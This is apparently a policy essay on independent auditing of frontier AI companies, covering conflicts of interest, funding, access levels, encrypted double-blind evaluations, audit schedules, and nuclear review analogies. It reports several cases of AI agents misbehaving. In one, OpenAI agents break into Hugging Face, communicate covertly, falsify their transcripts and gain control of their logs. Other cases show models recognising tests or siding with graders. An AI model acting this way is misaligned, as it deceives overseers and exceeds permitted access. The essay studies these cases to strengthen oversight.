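- Section 2.4, on conflicts of interest. The evaluator must clearly disclose any that are relevant.
- Section 2.4(3), on ownership. Disclosure extends to any equity stake that a competitor of the company holds in the evaluator.
- Section 2.4(5), on jobs. The evaluator must answer whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

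AEF-1 forbids control by the company under evaluation and otherwise relies mostly on disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), when companies had begun to promise embedded evaluators. Under its conditions, no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The letter also calls for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report, and for protection against retaliatory lawsuits. More than a hundred people signed it, including several who run evaluation groups that would compete for this work. The rule about other business would exclude many of their larger rivals, but it is still a sensible rule.

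In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's own members are independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. But Bak-Coleman objects to the structure and how it looks, whatever the individuals intend. Few people would trust an oil-industry monitor funded by a charity that oil investors support.

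People involved in the forum responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) then examined it for gaps.

The most obvious gap is that the question about jobs covers only present employment. An evaluator who left the company last month, has finished a consulting contract or holds a job offer can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found an example in an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR answered no although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another METR report, on OpenAI, credits someone who had recently left that company.

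Another gap is that Section 2.2 would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses its competitor Anthropic, or the reverse. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman claims only that the standard would not rule out Anthropic controlling Goodfire, not that Anthropic does. Two American heart associations are stricter in a similar case. When they write medical guidelines, an expert with ties to a competing drug maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

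Family ties are a third gap in the checklist. None of its specific questions would identify an evaluator whose sister owns shares in the company and offers them a job while the evaluation is under way.

These criticisms of the checklist are fair, but they are less damaging to the standard as a whole, because the general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts seems broad enough to cover a job offer or a sister's shares. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own report for the job talks, so METR evidently disclosed them even though the specific question did not require it. A less scrupulous evaluator could answer "no" and disclose nothing more.

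Disclosure also leaves the conflicted person in place, which is the more serious problem. Readers learn to trust the report a little less, but not how much less or which findings to doubt. Stricter rules could exclude people who understand how a frontier developer works, since many of them learned it by working for one. The heart associations' approach looks like a good compromise. Under it, someone who recently left OpenAI could explain its systems to the team but would have no say in the conclusions about OpenAI.

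### Who pays AI evaluators now

Most established evaluators are nonprofits, and CNBC reports that they lack a settled business model. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

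A donor who owns shares in AI companies has less influence over an evaluator than a client does, because the donor does not usually choose who evaluates which model or argue over the draft. But a nonprofit with few donors would struggle to survive losing one. The resulting bias need not favour the companies. Donors who worry about human extinction may fund a search for catastrophic dangers and neglect more ordinary harms. The Center for Democracy and Technology has warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most.

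Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Faculty will test models and their safeguards, and try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) points out this awkward combination in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces the preference for pooled or state money to Anthropic's June policy framework. Anthropic was also discussing a pilot with METR, in which METR would use its own funds. Anthropic understandably did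 not wait for a pool, since none existed, but a temporary arrangement worth this much may be hard to end.

The deal fits badly with the forum's letter, published the same day. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. In December 2025, it and Anthropic set up a joint business group to help large companies use Claude, Anthropic's model. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, whoever paid for the report.

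Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small nonprofit with one large contract might not be. But the Andersen case is a reason to look at Faculty as well as its parent. If Faculty's managers depend on the Anthropic contract for their budget and promotions, Accenture's size will do little to protect their independence. The planned investment also gives Accenture a reason to keep frontier developers happy, because they are the most likely buyers of what it is building. The contract is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for several developers and depend less on each.

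### Comparing the remedies

A levy would remove the direct fee. Each large developer would pay a fixed share into a pool, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and would owe the same amount whether its report was good or bad. In accounting, a levy on public companies and brokers already funds the US oversight board. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommends learning from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began in the nineteenth century as associations of boiler owners who paid for inspectors together. A pool does little good if its contributors decide who gets the money, since evaluators would then have to please the whole industry. Government funding avoids that problem but exposes evaluators to budget cuts and to pressure from ministers who want good news about AI.

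Having a regulator assign auditors goes further, because it stops companies from shopping for a lenient one. It was part of the Gujarat package and would work well with a levy. With so few AI evaluators, the regulator would probably have to match them to companies by skill, and let a company object to an auditor for a stated reason such as a conflict of interest. It would also need to set the fee, or auditors would have to skimp on the work. This makes the regulator powerful, and developers will lobby it.

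Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors and gives the rest a licence they could lose. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors", like the accounting board, that could revoke accreditation. California's register is a modest start. But Gujarat's auditors were all certified when they made up readings. Licensing achieves little unless someone rechecks the auditors' work, and it does not stop a company from choosing the most lenient firm on the list.

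Cooling-off periods address the risk that evaluators will go easy on a company in the hope of a job there. Brundage and colleagues would apply them in both directions, so that evaluators could not go straight to work for a company they had assessed, and a company's employees could not leave and immediately evaluate it. A long ban would discourage good people from becoming evaluators. A shorter ban, limited to the companies a person has assessed, would remove most of the temptation and deter fewer good people.

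An auditor with a fixed term that nobody can renew or cut short has no hope of repeat work from that client and no fear of dismissal. Five years would give the auditor time to learn the system and follow it through several updates. That knowledge would still be lost when the term ended, unless the successor started a year early. The auditor might also go easy on the client in the final year to attract the next one, so fixed terms work better when a regulator also assigns the auditor's next client.

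Using several auditors at once is the easiest remedy to adopt now, because companies can do it without a new law. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. Three teams are harder for a company to win over than one, and outsiders can treat any disagreement between them as a warning. In its letter, the forum asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. Without that permission, a company could quote the most favorable report and ignore the others. Teams that share donors and former employers may also agree because of those ties rather than the evidence.

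For frontier AI, the most promising arrangement is probably to fund auditors through a levy, have a regulator assign them for terms of about five years, and have a second team recheck a sample of their factual findings. This is close to what worked in Gujarat, but with longer terms and narrower use of rechecks. It would need legislation, and until then, using several evaluators with different sources of funding is a reasonable substitute. Even under the full arrangement, auditors would still face one of the pressures, because they would depend on the developer for accounts, records and interviews unless the law also gave them a right to these.

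## What the auditor can see and test

An auditor with secure funding can still learn little about a model if the company only lets it type in questions and read the answers. Evaluators call this black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the logits (the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word) or some of the activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model produces a reply). With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the model's design, its training data and its developers' documents. These definitions follow *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI that Google supported.

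Companies have sound reasons to limit outside access to their models. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the company built around it. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, list seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. Developers restrict access because they fear such leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need.

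An auditor with complete access to one model would still miss much of what the company does. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many systems at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find the public chatbot well controlled without learning that a riskier internal tool exists. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors interview staff and read incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and records of computing use, which could reveal a large undisclosed training run. They also want auditors to test a version of the model without its guardrails, to see how much harm it could do if the guardrails failed. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

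Apollo Research, which tests models for covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, wants outsiders to see the training process too. Bad tendencies might appear partway through training and then become hidden before release, when most testing happens. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of research news, Apollo wants outsiders to test intermediate versions, read the training data and review how developers responded to each warning sign. A developer who repeatedly retrains a model on reasoning that looks better could teach it to hide the bad reasoning, even if each correction seemed sensible.

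### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine access, time and method. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, plus logits and a few internal documents | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
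| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; a long-running cover-up | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company hid no large training run | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
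| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, several separate teams | The company kept to an agreed limit, even if it was trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

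Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

For a long-lived system, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the model it tested is the one the company deploys, while an AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word for this.

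### Trading access for data and computing power

The AALs are based on the assumption that auditors learn more when they see more. Some evidence for this comes from an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other people to find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while a team limited to the model's public-style interface did not. That comparison alone cannot show whether the successful team needed the weights, the training data or both.

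Goyal and colleagues separated the resources more carefully. They built simulated auditors, each a small neural network called a probe, and varied three things:

- Access. The probe saw only the model's final answer, or also the scores behind it, or also the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
- Data. The probe had more or fewer of the model's responses to work with.
- Compute. The probe itself was larger or smaller.

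They trained a probe for each combination on cases where they knew the truth, then scored it on new cases. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the absolute difference between a model's average prediction for one group of people and its average for another. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with widely varying gaps. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using up to 100 responses instead of 4 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit from deeper access makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

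In the second task, when the auditor asked about one input, a dishonest company returned the model's response to a similar input that had the opposite answer. The researchers used 1,500 small models and scored each probe by how often it would rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest response, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only final answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many responses it had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. Together these gains raised the average to only about 0.7, so a probe with a full view of the model's layers still missed many fakes. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

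The third task used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers had examples of these models answering true-or-false questions honestly and lying on instruction. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, probes scored 0.90 on the same scale. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer, 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With Mistral's model, however, deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra data could make up for missing layers.

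An auditor can therefore sometimes substitute one resource for another. A company that refuses to open up its model could offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, and the audit would lose little. In detecting lies, thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for the missing layer. But if the auditor suspects the company of faking responses and sees only final answers, extra queries will not help, however many there are. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify the combination of access, data and compute for each kind of audit. That would help outside auditors, who usually see less than embedded evaluators such as those OpenAI named in November.

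Lie-detecting probes given all the available data and access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training transcripts usually made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. A real auditor has a harder task because it does not know which kind of lie to expect and may have no labelled examples.

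The study used tiny models in its first two tasks and measured "compute" only by the size of the probe. A cleverer method might achieve more with the same resources. The study did not vary access to training data, company records or staff, so its finding that extra layers add little is not an argument against giving auditors that access.

### Hiding the questions from the company

An auditor who tests a model through the company's own interface reveals its questions to the company. If those questions leak into training data, even by accident, the next model will look better than it is. The problem is worse for a long-lived system, because the auditor has to reuse questions to compare results from year to year. The auditor could avoid the leak by running the model on its own computers, but companies almost never share their weights for that.

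On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test that kept both secrets. Its partners included AVERI, Brundage's institute. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, a joint paper by the partners, describe the procedure:

1. One side rents a cloud computer with a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the cloud provider cannot read it.
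2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the software it expected.
3. Each side submits its code, and the other approves it. Either may black out secret parts, as long as those parts use only functions from an agreed list that cannot send data out.
4. The company uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed on.

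AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

The pilot fell short of the design in two ways that matter for trust. First, rebuilding Gemini's software from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Second, Google's own services verified the fingerprint, so anyone who suspected Google of cheating would still have to trust Google for part of the proof.

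The model was also an easy case because it fit on a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many linked together. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at under 5 per cent, using a figure from the chipmaker Nvidia, and found that the bottleneck was legal agreements and code review. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method can work, but not how safe Gemini is.

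### When the model recognises the test

The enclave hid the questions from Google, but Gemini still had to process them. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Joe Needham and others, which found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never does it in those. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests should expect to see the harmful behaviour once, compared with ten times in 1,000 real tasks. Running 100,000 tests would make the auditor more certain of an estimate that is still a tenth of the true rate, because more tests reduce random error but not the bias caused by the model recognising them.

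Training may make this worse, because it rewards a model for satisfying whatever grades it. The same digest reports that Apollo tested versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of training, after adapting them for the experiment. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version sided with the grader against the developers' wishes 40 per cent of the time, and a late version 87 per cent. This model had not had safety training, so a released product might do better.

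Auditors can check a model's written reasoning or its activations for signs that it recognizes a test, though the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest caution about relying on activations. They can also make tests more realistic. The most direct remedy is to read logs of what the model did outside an audit, but only the company holds those logs.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three outsiders read such logs after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access and their findings.

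OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones that METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the nature of the agents' test had contributed to their behaviour. The investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, as well as OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI had reported similar unsanctioned communication between agents since May, and further intrusions into its own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not pursue either.

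The investigators were due to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because they kept finding that their data was incomplete. By the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent.

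OpenAI then shared a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. They learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, in about 7 per cent of cases. A report based on the first two visits would have missed this. Any auditor working from records the company picked could use the same sampling check, which needs no access to the model.

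The investigators could not question the main model involved, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset and wiped it.

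The investigators could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from the company. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The model made mistakes that the investigators took a while to catch, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it lied but was not confident it would have noticed. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might well have refused to share the transcripts with it.

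METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI's feedback. It says that, apart from omissions disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, though it stands by its findings.

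The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were out of bounds, but carried on. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. The investigators could support these claims because they had the raw reasoning and had measured how complete their data was. They could not tell whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

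The investigation does not fit any one assurance level. The investigators had plenty of testing logs and information about past incidents, which auditors first receive at AAL-2, but they spent only six days on site, less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1.

### Records for the next auditor

A later auditor who wanted to recheck these findings, or to compare the system with its successor, would depend on what the company had kept. The gaps that METR ran into suggest much of the list:

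- Old model versions that somebody can still run. Locking away a dangerous model is prudent, but then nobody can test whether it would misbehave again. A sealed environment like the one Google and AVERI used might allow both.
- Intermediate versions and training data, for questions about where a behaviour came from.
- The setup around each model, including its instructions, filters, tools, memory and permissions.
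- Complete transcripts with the reasoning and the exact time of every action, saved before a reset can wipe them.
- A copy of the logs that the agents cannot reach. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that held their messages, and METR's copy dates from the day after. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but could not rule it out.
- The auditor's own questions and grading rules, and the version of any AI model that helped with the analysis.
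- Records of who decided what, and what they knew at the time.

The auditor should keep its own test questions, because they lose their value once the company has them. The company will have to hold most of the other archived material, which will need the same security as the company's current models because old weights are also worth stealing.

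## When a review is repeated, and what repetition misses

Good records help only if an auditor comes back to use them. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight.

### Fixed dates, material changes and constant monitoring

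A fixed interval is the easiest schedule to enforce. If a report due in March has not appeared by May, it is clearly late, and nobody has to argue about whether the system has changed enough to need one. Regular reviews also suit gradual problems, such as a safety team that loses a few people every quarter. But each review takes scarce specialists months, even in a year when little has changed, and a company that knows the date can improve its practices just for the review.

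A safeguard can also fail just after the auditor leaves. Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not cover contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In February 2026, while the filters were still off for those chats, Anthropic published a risk report, its own written argument about how much danger its models pose. It disclosed the gap in its next report, in August. Automatically counting the chats that bypassed the filters could have revealed the gap within a day.

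Reviews triggered by a material change focus effort where new risks are likely. The drawback is time pressure, because the company usually wants to release the new model soon. METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks. It looked at whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. It did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

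Someone must also decide which changes are material. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement on some test triggers a review. A developer could make four updates of 3 per cent each, for a total of more than 12 per cent, without triggering one. The rule should therefore compare each new version with the last reviewed version, not with the one just before it. Anthropic's policy similarly requires an extra analysis when the company releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. But a trigger based on capability would probably have missed the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, because flattering users was not a new capability.

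Continuous monitoring can catch problems that arise between reviews, and it is already used on a large scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a human.

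Humans see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. If the software misjudges a serious case as minor, or never flags it, probably nobody will read it. This matters because agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge, according to METR's Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). Constant monitoring therefore needs periodic audits, partly to check the monitor. An outside auditor could read a random sample of the transcripts that the software did not flag.

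### How old the public evidence is

Suppose an auditor examines a system every 12 months and the report takes 3 months to come out. The latest public evidence is then 3 months old when a report is published and 15 months old when the next one replaces it, with an average age of 9 months. If the company releases a new version every 2 months, the public evidence is four or five versions behind on average, and seven or eight behind just before the next report.

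The average age is the publication delay plus half the interval between audits. Other schedules give these results:

| Interval between audits | Delay before publication | Age of the latest public evidence | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 3 to 15 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 1 to 13 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 to 9 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 1 to 7 months | 4 months |
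| 3 months | 3 months | 3 to 6 months | 4.5 months |

Publishing each audit a month sooner lowers the average age of the latest published findings by a month, twice as much as shortening the interval between audits by a month. It is probably cheaper too, since it needs no extra audits. In Illinois, where the law sets no deadline for finishing the annual audit, the delay before publication could easily exceed three months.

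These figures apply to an audit whose evidence was all gathered on one day. In a long audit, some of the evidence will be older. Findings also go out of date at different rates. A finding about how the board handles bad news may hold for a year, while a test of a filter is of little use once the company has replaced the filter. It therefore seems better to let each finding lapse when its stated assumptions no longer hold, as Brundage and colleagues propose, than to give the whole report one expiry date.

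### Why three audits may find no more than one

More frequent audits keep the evidence up to date, but they do not necessarily find more faults. If each audit has a 0.4 probability of finding a certain fault, whatever the other audits found, the probability that three audits all miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. For ten audits, it is below 1 per cent.

Now suppose all the audits share a method that cannot detect half of all faults and finds each of the others with probability 0.8. A single audit still finds 40 per cent of faults, so after one audit the two cases look the same. But three audits now miss about 50 per cent of faults. That is all of the undetectable half and, on average, less than 1 per cent of the rest, so even a hundred audits would do hardly any better.

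Changing the method helps much more than repeating the audit again. If all three audits use the same method, the share of faults that they all miss is 50 per cent. If the third uses an equally good method, and the half of faults it cannot detect is unrelated to the first method's, the share falls to 31 per cent. If the new method can detect exactly the faults that the first could not, the share falls to 12 per cent. With money for three audits, it makes sense to use a new method for at least one, chosen to detect what the old one is likely to miss.

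Nobody knows the size of the blind share for AI audits, but comparing two auditors' lists gives a clue. Suppose one auditor finds ten faults and another, working separately, finds eight, four of which are also on the first list. The second auditor found 40 per cent of the first one's faults. If it finds the same share of all faults, the eight it found imply a total of about 20, six of which neither auditor found. The estimate will be too low if the auditors share a blind spot, so it works best when their methods differ a lot.

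Changing the method of an inspection can reveal flaws that repeating it would miss. Routine ultrasonic inspections of the steel vessel around Belgium's Doel 3 reactor had concentrated on the welds. In 2012, after three decades of operation, inspectors scanned the full height of the vessel wall next to the core for the first time and found about 8,000 small flaws, which had probably been there since the makers forged the steel in the 1970s. The regulator eventually let the reactor restart after further tests, so the flaws may not have been dangerous.

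Changing auditors, as mandatory rotation requires, does not help find what earlier reviews missed if the new firm runs the old firm's tests. An existing auditor with a new method may find more. However, an auditor that changed every test every year could not tell whether the system had become safer. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a small core of tests and replace the rest. Even the core needs replacing eventually, because a test that every new model passes cannot measure how much the models have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) already describes the abilities most relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

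### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of the more detailed published schedules. The version that took effect on 8 July commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and cover all public models and any internal ones that the company thinks pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. If Anthropic identifies such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

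Anthropic has kept to the interval so far. It published the first report under these rules in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, using the full 30 days allowed after the coverage date of 15 July. Under the original policy, which called for evaluations every three months, it finished one round three days late, according to its own history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That is a fair reason, and three days hardly matter, but a deadline puts little pressure on a company that can double the interval after missing it.

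The standards have also changed. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model described as "below the threshold" in both the February and August reports may therefore not have met the same test each time.

Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic considers to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and if the report's redactions are so large that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leadership, its board, or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps choose the board) decides whether the redactions are that large. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but it had not done so for the August report, according to the blogger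 Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

In a compulsory review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly. In the policy, Anthropic also promises an outside check of procedure about once a year. That check would not cover whether the company's conclusions are right, so Anthropic could publish two weak reports on time and still pass.

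Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy did not require. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The delay helped in this case, because METR could rely partly on evidence that had emerged since the model's release and had tested the prediction.

The reviews of the August report took longer than the 30 days that a compulsory reviewer would have had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage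 date.

By then Anthropic had newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October. METR dealt with this sensibly by publishing its verdict on the July models together with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on 11 weeks of work with much deeper access. The assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

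The two METR documents also expose a weakness in the policy's trigger. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that in August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a compulsory review begins only when the company notices a crossing, noticing late delays the review. In a stock market filing reported by UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not always recognised a major acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again.

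By 10 November, Anthropic had changed the filing to say that it "has met" the threshold, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. If it covers a model past the threshold and is heavily redacted, the policy will require a full outside review, apparently for the first time. A safer rule would let either the company or an outside reviewer declare that a model has crossed the threshold.

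### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

Nuclear plants run for decades while their equipment ages and their owners modify them, so their safety cases can go out of date. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide SSG-25 (2013) recommends a periodic safety review about every ten years, in addition to routine inspections and special reviews after incidents. The operator carries out the periodic review and the national regulator judges the result, so it is not an independent audit.

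The guide divides the work into 14 "safety factors", including the plant's design, the actual condition of its equipment, ageing, hazards such as floods and earthquakes, experience at other plants, safety culture, and emergency planning. The operator also assesses the factors together, because weaknesses that look minor alone may be serious in combination. The operator compares the plant with current standards as well as the ones it was built to, and looks for reasonable improvements.

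France has used these reviews to demand expensive changes. In February 2021 its regulator, then called ASN, set conditions for running the country's 32 oldest operating reactors beyond their fourth ten-yearly review, when they are about 40 years old. The owner, EDF, had to bring them closer to the safety level of the EPR, a much newer design. The work includes installing a system to spread out and cool molten fuel so that it does not melt through the concrete base. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 also prompted some of these changes, and they might have happened anyway. But without a review against current standards, EDF could have argued more easily that reactors that met their original rules needed nothing more.

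Japan had periodic safety reviews before Fukushima too. The plant's designers assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres. Its owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009, using a method that relied heavily on earthquakes in the historical record. In 2008 TEPCO staff calculated the effect of a large earthquake off Fukushima, where the records showed none of that kind, and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked for further study and did not act on the result. The tsunami in March 2011 reached roughly 14 to 15 metres.

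Repeating the old method had moved the estimate by a few metres, while changing one assumption had brought it close to the actual figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident found that Japan's rules on periodic reviews and hazard reassessment fell short of international practice. In February 2011, a month before the disaster, the Japanese regulator had approved another ten years of operation for the plant's oldest reactor.

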